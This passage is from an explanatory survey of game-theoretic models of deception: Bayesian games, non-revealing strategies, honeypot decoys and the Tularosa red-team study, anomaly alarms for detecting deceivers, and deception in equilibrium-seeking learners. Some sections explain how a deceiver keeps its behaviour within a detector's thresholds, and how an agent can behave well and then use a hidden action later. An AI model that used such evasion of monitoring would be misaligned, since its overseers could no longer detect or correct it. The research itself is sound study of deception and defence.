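A bank customer who has read about phone fraud knows that an unexpected caller may work for the bank or may be a thief, and has some idea how likely each is. Most marks in the planning models had only one picture of the situation. A mark that allows for a deceiver from the start is harder to surprise. Much of game theory goes further and assumes that the mark also knows how a deceiver would behave.

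### A probability for each type of opponent

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, set out the standard model. When players are unsure about each other, a player's choice depends on what it thinks the other wants, on what it thinks the other thinks it wants, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game. The lottery gives each player a *type*, which covers its preferences, its possible actions and what it knows. Players learn their own type but not the others', and everyone knows the odds. The result is a *Bayesian game*, and economists call the shared odds a *common prior*. (Harsanyi's word for beliefs that all follow from one such lottery is "consistent". He also considers games in which they don't.)

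Suppose that one caller in twenty is a thief, that thieves always ask the customer to move money, and that genuine staff do so in one call in a hundred. After such a request, the probability that the caller is a thief is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

If thieves make the request in only one call in five, it is weaker evidence, and the probability that a caller who makes it is a thief falls to 51 percent, but four out of five of the thieves' calls then bring in nothing. In an equilibrium of a Bayesian game, every type's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies, so the customer's calculation uses the thieves' actual strategy. A thief can therefore gain by behaving like honest staff, but not from the customer having false beliefs about how thieves behave.

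The deception is never exposed to this customer in the sense used for other marks, because every call fits at least one of the two explanations. The evidence only makes one explanation more likely and the other less likely.

Sasaki and Kijima show that any simple hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. Each player gets one type for every picture of the game that any player holds, and each type is certain that the others share its picture. If the mark has never heard of an action, the Bayesian game includes it but gives it a payoff of minus infinity in the mark's picture, so the mark is sure that nobody will take it. The hypergame's equilibria, of the two kinds they examine, carry over to the Bayesian game.

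The beliefs in the rewritten game are inconsistent in Harsanyi's sense, meaning that no single lottery could produce both players' beliefs. In the rock-paper-scissors game where one player doesn't know about scissors, that player is certain that its opponent doesn't know either, and is always wrong. The deceiver benefits from this difference in beliefs.

The two models also differ when the deception is exposed. A mark that had thought of scissors, and believed the move was disastrous for anyone who played it, would wonder why its opponent wanted to lose. A mark that had never thought of scissors would learn that the move exists, and might see at once that it beats paper. Sasaki and Kijima point out that this second mark's new view of the game may differ from the one in the rewritten game. Bayes' rule is undefined after an event that the mark considered impossible, so it can't be used to work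 out the new view.

Kulkarni and colleagues chose hypergames for their work on decoys because the intruder doesn't know that it is mistaken about anything. Kulkarni and Fu add the practical reason that a hypergame takes less computation. The planner has to consider only a few perceptual games, whereas solving a Bayesian game means finding best replies for every belief about types that could arise.

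### Playing so that the mark learns nothing

The word "non-revealing" has an older meaning in game theory, from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains their model. Chance selects one of several games, and only one player learns which. The two players then play that game repeatedly. Each sees the other's moves but not necessarily the payoffs, and whatever one player gains, the other loses. The uninformed player knows the possible games and their probabilities, and knows that its opponent is better informed. The informed player's strategy is non-revealing if it doesn't depend on which game chance selected, so that watching it doesn't change the probabilities the other player assigns to the games.

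One of Renault's examples can be told as a story about a burglar and a guard. The money is in vault A or vault B, with equal probability, and only the burglar knows which. Every night he goes to one vault while the guard watches one. The guard finds out which vault the burglar went to but not whether he took anything, and the bank replaces any missing money before the next night. (This is artificial, but it keeps the guard from learning the answer by counting the money.) The burglar's gains are:

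| Money is in | Burglar goes to | Guard at B | Guard at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 |

If the burglar goes straight to the money on the first night, he has an even chance of finding it unguarded, so he gains 1/2 on average. But the guard then knows where the money is and stands there every night after that, so the burglar gains nothing more.

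Alternatively, he can ignore what he knows. Let p be the probability the guard gives to vault A, and suppose that the burglar goes to A with probability x whether or not the money is there. He gains xp on average if the guard is at B, and (1 − x)(1 − p) if the guard is at A. The guard will choose whichever is smaller, so the burglar does best by making them equal, which means setting x = 1 − p. His average gain is then

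u(p) = p(1 − p).

With p = 1/2, the burglar tosses a coin every night and gains an average of 1/4 a night. Half of his visits are to an empty vault, but the guard learns nothing from his visits. Over ten nights he gains 2.5 on average, compared with 0.5 if he goes straight to the money from the start. If he tosses a coin for nine nights and goes straight to the money on the last, he averages 2.75 in total. That extra gain hardly matters over many nights, and Renault shows that the burglar can't average more than 1/4 a night in the long run.

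In Renault's other 2×2 example, the informed player should do the opposite. Suppose a smuggler can take a north road or a south road. Each has a barrier, but only one barrier works, and only the smuggler knows which. Each night, an officer staffs one barrier and catches the smuggler if he takes that road and the barrier works. The smuggler loses 1 each time he is caught, and nothing else affects his payoff.

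If the smuggler ignores what he knows, a similar calculation gives an average payoff of u(p) = −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the south barrier works. With p = 1/2, he loses 1/4 a night. But if he always takes the road with the broken barrier, he loses nothing. After one night the officer learns which barrier works, but he can't use this knowledge.

### Revealing part of the truth

Aumann and Maschler's main theorem covers both examples. The informed player's best long-run average is cav u(p), the value at p of the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never lies below a line segment joining two of its points. For the burglar, u is already concave, so he can't do better than ignore his information. For the smuggler, u is zero at both ends and negative in between, so the smallest concave function nowhere below u is zero everywhere.

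The theorem holds because the informed player can split the mark's belief. If the player behaves differently in the two cases, the mark's probability moves from p to one of several new values, whose average is still p. The player then earns the average of u at those values. The smuggler splits the officer's belief into 0 and 1, where u is highest.

Renault gives a third example in which the best split is partial:

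| State | Informed player's row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| a | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| b | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| b | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

States a and b are equally likely at first. If the informed player reveals the state, the mark plays Middle in a or Left in b, and the informed player gets nothing. If the informed player reveals nothing, the mark plays Right, and the informed player still gets nothing on average.

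The informed player's solution is to choose a row once and play it forever, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. When the mark sees Top, it raises its probability for state a from 1/2 to 3/4. Against Top, the mark now loses an average of 3 by playing Left and 1 by playing Middle or Right. The same happens in reverse after Bottom, so the informed player gains 1 in every round.

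In a quarter of plays, this mark ends up thinking the wrong state is more likely, but it is still hard to call it deceived. It knows the informed player's strategy, which it needs to update its probabilities, and when it is 75 percent sure of a state, it is right three times in four. In state a, its probability for a ends at 3/4 three times in four and at 1/4 otherwise, so on average it rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

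An informed player can keep such a mark ignorant, and can mislead it on particular occasions, but no strategy can make its belief in the truth fall on average. Let p be the probability the mark initially gives to state a, and q the probability it finally gives. The average of q over all plays is p. Over the plays in which a is the true state, the average is E(q²)/p, which is at least p because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.

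The guard in the burglar's game is therefore uninformed but not deceived. He knows that the burglar knows where the money is and is tossing a coin to hide its location. He believes nothing false, and there is no deception for him to discover. This is secrecy, much like the convoy's hidden destination, and it doesn't meet Fu's definition of non-revealing deception.

Renault also gives a limit on how fast the mark can learn. When there are two equally likely states, the mark's probability changes by an average of at most 1/(2√T) per round over T rounds. The limit is 5 percentage points per round over 100 rounds, and half a point over 10,000. For most of a very long game, the informed player reveals almost nothing because it has little left to reveal.

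These results concern players who care about their long-run average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend part of the theory to other payoffs that depend on how play goes in the long run. The most the informed player can guarantee is still the concave function built from the non-revealing game. But they also give an example in which the game has no value, so the uninformed player can't hold its opponent to that amount.

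### When the mark's information can be falsified

The same reasoning applies when a deceiver interferes with the information the mark receives. Suppose an invader is equally likely to land on either of two beaches, and scouts report which one it is preparing to use. The invader can falsify a certain share of the reports, and the defender can't tell which ones. The rest are correct. The table shows how often the defender guards the right beach.

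| Share of reports the invader can falsify | Defender who trusts every report | Defender who knows the invader's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

In the last row, the invader needs a different plan for each defender. Against the trusting defender, it should falsify every report it can. If it did that against the other defender, that defender would always go to the beach opposite the one reported and be right 80 percent of the time. The invader should instead falsify five in eight of the reports it controls, so that exactly half of all reports are true and the defender learns nothing from them.

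Without scouts, either defender would guard the right beach half the time. A defender who knows the invader's strategy can't do worse than this with scouts, because it can ignore their reports. The trusting defender can do worse, and in the last row the scouts reduce its chance of being right by 30 percentage points. So deception can remove the benefit of scouts for the first defender, but it can make them harmful only to a defender who doesn't suspect it.

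### Marks who know only averages

It is a strong assumption that the mark knows exactly how each type of opponent behaves. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) keeps equilibrium but lets the mark's knowledge be coarse, as long as it is correct. The mark adopts the simplest theory that fits what it knows. In an earlier version, *Towards a theory of deception*, the mark knows only how others behave on average over a group of situations.

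This can lead to deception. Suppose a buyer places nine small orders with a seller and then a large one. Half of all sellers are honest and deliver everything. The other half are opportunists, who deliver the small orders but take the money for the large one without delivering it. The buyer knows that half of sellers are opportunists and that opportunists deliver 90 percent of their orders. But it doesn't know that delivery depends on the size of the order, so it assumes an opportunist has a 90 percent chance of delivering each one.

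After nine deliveries, a buyer who knew the opportunists' strategy would still think that the seller had an even chance of being honest, because both kinds always deliver small orders. The coarse buyer reasons that an opportunist would have delivered all nine with a probability of only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. It therefore concludes that the seller is honest with probability

1 / (1 + 0.39) ≈ 72%,

and expects the large order to arrive with probability 97 percent. The true figure is 50 percent.

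When the seller is an opportunist, the coarse buyer's belief in the truth always falls from 50 to 28 percent. A seller could not do this every time to a buyer who knew its strategy. Ettinger and Jehiel connect their theory to the *fundamental attribution error*, people's tendency to explain behavior by character when the situation explains it better. The buyer takes nine deliveries as evidence of an honest seller, though they show only that the orders were small.

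The buyer knows that deception is possible and assigns it a probability, but is still deceived. Even losing the large order doesn't contradict its beliefs, because it had given that outcome a chance of about 3 percent. It now concludes, rightly, that the seller was an opportunist. Its figure of 90 percent is still correct, so the next opportunist can do the same thing. The buyer would have to keep separate records for large and small orders to find its mistake.

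Ettinger and Jehiel apply the theory to bargaining and find a deceptive tactic there. In the earlier version, they also show that coarse reasoning can make a reputation valuable in zero-sum games. An opponent who knew the player's strategy would not be fooled by such a reputation.

### Planning for naive and aware attackers

A deceiver often doesn't know how much the mark suspects. Anwar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Honeypot-Based Cyber Deception Against Malicious Reconnaissance via Hypergame Theory*, describe a game by Schlenker and colleagues in which a defender chooses deceptive answers to an attacker's scans of a network. The attacker may or may not know about the deception, and the defender's best plan can differ between the two cases.

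In an example network of four machines, one is a database worth 10 to an attacker, and the other three are worth 1 each. The defender can make any machine look like either kind, and the attacker chooses one machine to attack. A *naive* attacker believes what a scan shows. An *aware* attacker knows how the defender disguises machines but can't tell apart machines that look the same.

| What the scan shows | Naive attacker's average gain | Aware attacker's average gain |
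|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10 | 10 |
| The database looks ordinary and one ordinary machine looks like the database | 1 | 4 |
| All four machines look the same | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Swapping two machines works best against the naive attacker, who attacks the false database. The aware attacker avoids it and picks one of the other three, which are worth 4 on average. The defender's best plan against the aware attacker is to make all four machines look alike, which reduces the attacker's average gain to 3.25. No disguise can reduce it further, because an aware attacker can always ignore the scan and pick a machine at random.

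If the attacker is aware of the trick with probability θ, swapping gives it an average gain of 1 + 3θ, which is less than 3.25 when θ is below 0.75. So a defender who thinks that two attackers in three know about the trick should still use it. A planner who required certainty that the attacker was unaware would reject this plan, even though it is better on average.

Real attackers may fall somewhere in between. In Anwar and colleagues' model, the attacker knows that there may be honeypots and, by default, recognizes a simple one half the time and a more realistic one a fifth of the time. Realistic honeypots cost more, so the defender has to decide where they are worth the money.

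### The Tularosa study

Security researchers have disagreed about whether it helps to keep a deceptive defence secret. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey by Fraunholz and colleagues, which reported that deception is significantly more effective when attackers don't know about it. Yuill and colleagues, however, expected attackers who did know to start seeing deception where there was none.

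The Tularosa study examined the question with *red teamers*, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find weak points. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues analysed 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines, gathering information as if for a later attack.

The experiment varied two things. Half of the groups had 50 decoys added to the network. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. Separately, half of the groups read the sentence "There may be deception on the network." Some of those who read it faced decoys and some did not. (One passage in the 2021 paper says that the groups with decoys got the warning, but its table of conditions and the original design both assign it to the informed groups.)

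Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and participants reported their findings as they went. Several measures concern EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that would work on some of the real machines.

| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
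| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, group total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

The decoys hindered the attackers. Participants who faced them reported significantly fewer successes and sent less traffic to real machines. When these participants typed a command that named a particular machine, that machine was a decoy about half the time. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, which would have given a defender early warning. The difference in copied files was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

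### What the warning changed

To find out whether the attackers' unawareness mattered, the most useful comparison is between the two groups that faced decoys:

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before first contact with a decoy | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Average number of decoys chosen as targets in the main attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Average number of decoy alarms | 12,090 | 19,668 |
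| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The warning didn't make participants more careful. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many participants went looking for the deception, and one wrote that this had wasted a lot of time. In an earlier pilot study, participants who were told specifically to expect decoys did slow down at first, so the vagueness of the warning may have mattered.

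The participants who faced decoys without a warning lost time in another way, because they tended to retry attacks that had failed. They saw nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants blamed their tools or themselves, which is how a deceiver would hope an unaware mark explains a surprise.

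Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. He had been warned, and he also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," he reported. Levine describes the same trade-off in suspicious people.

Some participants who had been warned but faced no decoys also blamed deception for their failures. Participants in this condition reported an average of 4.8 successes, compared with 8.4 in the control group, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. They think their simulated network was too tidy, and that a real one would have given suspicious attackers more odd behavior to misread.

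Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys remain effective when attackers know about them, and may be more effective. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, since decoys did at least as well against warned participants as against unwarned ones on most of the reported measures. However, the warned participants were not told which machines were false, or even that there were decoys. In the terms used for the bank's customers, they were forewarned but far from informed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that telling attackers how each decoy was set up would make decoys less effective.

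The evidence for the second part is weaker. Some of the results Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite for it, such as those on EternalBlue attacks and the use of a stolen administrator account, compare the group that had both decoys and a warning with the group that had neither. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the decoys. The printed p-value for the stolen account result is 0.0034, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.034. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also ran many comparisons and, for lack of space, left out those that weren't significant, so readers can't tell how many of the positive results to expect by chance.

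More contact with decoys isn't always good for the defender, either. In the decoy games, a decoy protects the network only if the intruder enters it and gets stuck. The experiment's closest measure of this is probably whether a participant tried to log in, and the warning halved the number who did. Yet warned participants also aimed more attacks at decoys. Whether the warning helped or hurt the defender depends on which of these counts as falling for the trap.

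These results suggest that requiring unawareness would be a mistake for a defender that mainly wants to slow intruders and detect them early. That requirement would rule out plans that work on intruders who suspect something, and the defender might gain by announcing that there is deception. The requirement makes more sense when the mark must believe one particular falsehood, such as that a certain machine holds the customer database. It also makes more sense for the intruder in Fu's model, since a defender who suspects an intrusion can lock the intruder out. The Tularosa study had no human defenders, so it offers no evidence about that case.

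Participants in the study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had only a day, although more than half said their usual engagements lasted a week or longer, and they faced no penalty for being caught. Attackers with more time and more to lose might learn to avoid decoys. But the decoys were very simple, and the researchers expect more realistic ones to work better.

A warning may also affect marks on later occasions. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a design with a second day, on which nobody received a warning. The groups that had faced decoys on the first day now faced none, and the control group faced them for the first time. The group that had been warned of deception when there were no decoys again faced a network without them. Comparing the two days can show whether people who have once been told to expect deception go on expecting it, which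 would matter to any deceiver that meets the same mark twice.

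## Marks who test for deception and learn

The mark in a Bayesian game knows how a deceiver would behave, which few real marks do. A mark that lacks this knowledge can still notice that something is wrong, or learn from its own results, without working out what the deceiver is doing.

### Levels of reasoning about other minds

A card player may think only about her own hand, or also about what her opponent holds, or about what her opponent thinks she holds, and so on. Psychologists call the number of such steps a player's *depth of mentalising*. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study deceivers that can take more steps than the mark. Their journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), has fuller results.

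The lowest players in the hierarchy, at level −1, react to events and have no model of anyone else. Every other player models its opponents as one level below itself, so a level-0 player models them as level −1. A level-1 player models them as level 0, including what they believe.

A level-k mark can't represent the plan of a level-(k + 1) deceiver, because that plan contains a complete model of the mark. The mark would have to model an opponent that models the mark, including the mark's model of the opponent, and so on without end. Adding a level would let the mark see through this deceiver, but not through a deceiver one level above that.

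Alon and colleagues count a policy as deceptive if the deceiver gains from it, the mark forms a false belief, the belief leads the mark to act against its own interest, and the mark stays unaware of the deception. They derive the last condition from the difference in depth, since a mark that can't represent a plan can't recognize it. But a mark can notice that something is wrong without recognizing the plan, and the defence that Alon and colleagues propose relies on this.

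### Posing as a random sender

Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, but if it refuses, neither gets anything.

The receiver is a level-0 mark that believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep more than a threshold, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, and raise their offers when the receiver refuses. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from a threshold sender. Refusing has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

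A level-1 sender can work this out. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The mark takes it for a random sender and keeps accepting. On average, the deceiver keeps 40 percent more than the mark expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70 percent more if its threshold is 0.5.

Unlike the mark in Fu's model, this one weighs probabilities, but they don't help it detect the deception. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so twelve miserly offers in a row are as probable as any other sequence of twelve. To catch the deceiver, the mark has to look at the pattern of the offers or at what it has earned from them.

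### The detection rule

The defence does both. In its name, the Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) stands for opponents outside the mark's models, and IPOMDP for a kind of planning model in which players have beliefs about each other's beliefs. After each round, the mark applies two tests to every type of opponent it can imagine:

1. *Typical behavior.* The mark simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well. The real offers pass if their compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones.
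2. *Expected reward.* The mark also simulates how much it would have earned from that type by now. Its real total passes if it lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles.

A type remains a possible explanation only if it has passed both tests in every round so far:

fₜ(θ) = fₜ₋₁(θ) × Z₁(θ) × Z₂(θ),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are 1 if type θ passes the test and 0 if it fails. The mark raises the alarm when f is 0 for every type. Fu's belief set works in a similar way, since exposure comes when no honest explanation is left. But Fu's mark drops an explanation only when it becomes impossible, while this one also drops explanations that have become implausible.

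To stay unnoticed under the reward test, a deceiver has to give the mark enough reward. Over 12 rounds, a random sender offers six units on average. With ω set to 0.1, the mark's final total must be at least about 4.5 to pass. A deceiver that offered 0.5 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other eleven would give only 1.6 and fail. A deceiver that knows the rule can pass through the last round, but only by giving the mark about three quarters of what a random sender would.

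Once the alarm goes off, the mark can no longer predict its opponent, so it switches to a policy that doesn't depend on a prediction, which in this game means refusing every further offer. Alon and colleagues compare this to quitting a game, against one's immediate interest, to avoid being taken advantage of. Refusing costs both players money, but the deceiver can anticipate the refusals and has a reason to avoid provoking them.

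### What the alarm gains and costs

The table gives the mark's approximate reward per round.

| Sender | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | up to 0.2, depending on the settings |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | less than 0.1, except at the loosest settings |
| Genuinely random sender | 0.5 | 0.4 at loose settings, less at strict ones |

The deceivers adapt to the alarm by varying their offers and keeping the mark's total within bounds. When the offers needed to avoid the alarm no longer benefit them, they set it off. The reward test usually detects them before the behavior test does. At one pair of settings, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the mark's by more than 40 percent.

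A more equal split isn't always better for the mark. The deceiver with the higher threshold soon triggers the alarm, and then both players earn nothing for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues see this as deterrence. Deterring a sender benefits the mark only if the mark has a better alternative to playing with that sender, and the experiment includes none.

False alarms are the larger problem. A genuinely random sender triggers the alarm in somewhat under half of games even at the loosest settings, and in nearly all games at the strictest. False alarms accumulate under this rule because each test can reject up to a fifth of honest senders in any round when δ and ω are 0.1, and the mark never reconsiders a type it has rejected.

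The reward test also has an upper limit. Under the printed rule, with ω at 0.3, a random sender triggers the alarm immediately if its first offer is 0.8 or more, which happens three times in eleven. Alon and colleagues point out that the mark could drop the upper limit. However, this deception also begins with a generous offer.

At loose settings, then, the mark loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender and gains at most about 0.1 against the deceiver with the lower threshold. If those were the only two senders, the alarm would pay only where deceivers were at least as common as random senders. (The best results came with low values of both δ and ω. The paper describes a small ω as a tight limit in places, but the printed rule makes it a loose one.)

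An alarm also doesn't show that anyone is deceiving the mark, which may simply have had the wrong idea of how ordinary senders behave.

### A deceiver that needs the alarm

In the second test game, Renault's informed player chooses the row and does best by revealing only part of the truth. In state a, the column player loses 4 by playing Left and nothing by playing Middle. In state b, these losses are swapped. The players learn their payoffs only after 12 rounds, so the mark can't use the reward test.

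Suppose the state is a:

| Row player | Column player | What happens | Row player's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| level −1 | level 0 | Top reveals the state, and the column player chooses Middle | 0 |
| level 1 | level 0 | Bottom suggests state b, and the column player chooses Left | about 3.5 on average |
| level 1 | level 2 | the column player sees through the bluff and chooses Right | −2 |
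| level 1 with the alarm | level 2 | after the alarm, Top against Middle | 0 |

In the third row, the deceiver has become the mark. It cannot represent an opponent that models its bluff, so without the alarm it attributes the odd replies to chance and keeps losing. With the alarm, it detects that a level-0 player would rarely make those choices and switches to the row whose worst outcome is least bad.

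This stops the loss but is very cautious. The row player could have revealed the state only in part, as in Renault's solution, and averaged at least 1 per round whatever the column player did. The alarm signals that the row player should stop trusting its model of the opponent, but it doesn't show how the player could make better use of what it knows.

### A mark that learns from every trip

A mark can also improve by finding out afterwards what the deceiver did. Cao and colleagues again use a traveller with a hidden destination, but the same mark watches 400 trips. The maps are grids of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 cells, with five possible destinations.

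The mark is a small neural network trained on honest, efficient routes before the first trip. On each trip, it sees the first 40 to 60 percent of the route and gives each destination a probability. It then sees the whole route and the true destination, and updates its model. The traveller learns what the mark predicted. Cao and colleagues repeat the experiment 100 times.

Liu and colleagues' method, which keeps the destination ambiguous, works well at first because the mark has seen only honest routes. But it produces much the same route every time, and the mark learns where that route ends. By the last trip, the mark can identify the destination early from the detour that used to hide it.

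Changing the route after each trip in response to the mark's last prediction isn't enough either, because the traveller is always preparing for the mark as it was on the previous trip and falls further behind over many trips. The proposed remedy adds a second adjustment every two trips, in which the planner uses the mark's recent predictions to choose a better starting point for its next changes, so that it can adapt faster.

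Throughout the 400 trips, the mark gave the true destination a lower probability with this remedy than with any other method, though the routes were slightly longer. Cao and colleagues argue that the planner anticipates how the mark will learn. But their proof relies on second-order terms, and the software leaves out at least some of these to save computing time. The routes also became much more varied, which may be enough to explain the lower probability.

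In another test, pirates head for whichever destination the mark considers most likely and try to catch the traveller on the way. The more trips the mark had watched, the more often the pirates caught the traveller, whichever method the traveller used. The capture rate rose most slowly with the new method, so that method slows the mark's learning but doesn't prevent it.

It isn't clear how much the mark learns from the routes. The paper says in one place that the destination changes at random from trip to trip, and in another that the start and destination are chosen at the beginning of the experiment. If they stay the same for all 400 trips, a mark could learn to name the right destination without looking at the route.

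This mark doesn't have to consider whether anyone means to mislead it, because it only needs to know which routes lead where. But it has to find out what really happened after every trip, and a deceiver that stays unnoticed withholds that information. The mark in the eight-state decoy game believes it has kept the deceiver from reaching its goal, so if it played 400 times and learned from the results, it would count 400 defeats as successes.

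### A mark that learns the wrong lesson

Some players don't know how their own payoffs depend on what they do. A shop can look for its best price by varying the price slightly and watching its profit. If profit rises and falls with the price, the shop should charge more. When several players do this at once, each varies its action at a different frequency to distinguish its own effect from everyone else's. In many games, this leads them close to a Nash equilibrium even though none of them knows the game.

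Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, show how one player can exploit the method. The deceiver finds out the frequency of the mark's variation and adds a copy of it to its own action. The mark's costs now move in time with its own variation partly because of what the deceiver is doing, and the mark attributes the whole effect to itself. On average, the mark changes its action x₁ at the rate

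−k(∂J₁/∂x₁ + δ ∂J₁/∂x₂),

where J₁ is the mark's cost, x₂ is the deceiver's action, k sets the speed of learning, and δ is the relative size of the copy. The mark means to measure only the first term. The deceiver adjusts δ until its own profit reaches a target.

In the main example, two firms sell 100 units between them whatever they charge. Each unit costs either firm 30 to make, and customers prefer the mark's product. The formulas in the paper give these results:

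| Deceiver's profit | Mark's price | Deceiver's price | Mark's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 (no deception) | 43.33 | 36.67 | 889 |
| 500 | 50.00 | 40.00 | 1,000 |
| 889 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 889 |
| 1,000 | 58.28 | 44.14 | 828 |

When the mark tries a slightly higher price, the deceiver's price rises with it, so the mark loses fewer customers than it otherwise would and concludes that it can charge more. As long as the deceiver aims for a profit below 889, the mark also earns more than it would have without deception. Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception. The customers pay for both firms' gains, because the model assumes they buy 100 units at any price. That assumption also lets the deceiver reach any profit it likes, although a higher target requires the firms to start closer to the final prices.

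A game is immune to this trick if the deceiver's action affects the mark's cost in fixed proportion to the effect of the mark's own action. The two terms in the formula then reach zero together, and the mark settles where it would have settled without the trick. The pricing game is not immune under any choice of costs or demand.

A mark that varies its action at random makes the deceiver's task harder. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) studies players that act this way. The deceiver has to measure the mark's signal continuously, because knowing a frequency is no longer enough. If it can do this, the random signals vary fast enough, and the players start close enough to the new resting point, they approach that point with a probability near one. In the paper's two-player example, deception moves the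 actions from (−1, −1) to about (−0.64, −1.18). The deceiver's cost falls from 0.5 to −2, while the mark's rises from −1 to about −0.06.

The alarm that Alon and colleagues designed would not help this mark, which has no model of its opponent or forecast of its own earnings to check its observations against. Even a forecast might not help much, since the mark's profit often goes up in the pricing game. If the mark could see the deceiver's action, though, it could compare that action with its own random signal. Over a long period, an honest player's action should show almost no correlation with that signal.

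### When there is nothing left to discover

Players who keep learning may eventually have nothing more to find out. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities that a player had considered, from discovery, which adds possibilities that the player had never thought of.

In the first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the agent has a third action she has never thought of, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. He takes it because it is his best choice. The next time, she knows about that action and does the job herself.

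Schipper calls the first game *self-destroying* because rational play changes the manager's view of it. The second is *self-confirming* because rational play reveals nothing new to anyone. Schipper proves that from any finite game of this kind, rational play can lead to a self-confirming game, and that this game has an equilibrium. The process ends because there are finitely many actions to discover and the players don't forget them.

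Learning needn't lead the players to the truth, or even to a shared view. Each player may remain unaware of something the other knows, as long as rational play never reveals it.

A permanent deception, like the one in the eight-state game, is self-confirming for the mark. In the four-state game, the winning move exposes the deception. The theorem therefore allows permanent deception, but only about things that the players' best moves never reveal.

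The theorem covers players who never suspect that they haven't thought of something, but Schipper outlines an extension to players who do. The mark in the ultimatum game becomes such a player once its alarm goes off.

The theorem also assumes that players care only about the current round. The agent takes his 10 at once, even though he loses every later job by doing so. A more patient agent might behave well for years and save the hidden action for a more valuable job. The manager would discover nothing and keep her view of the game until he chose to use it.
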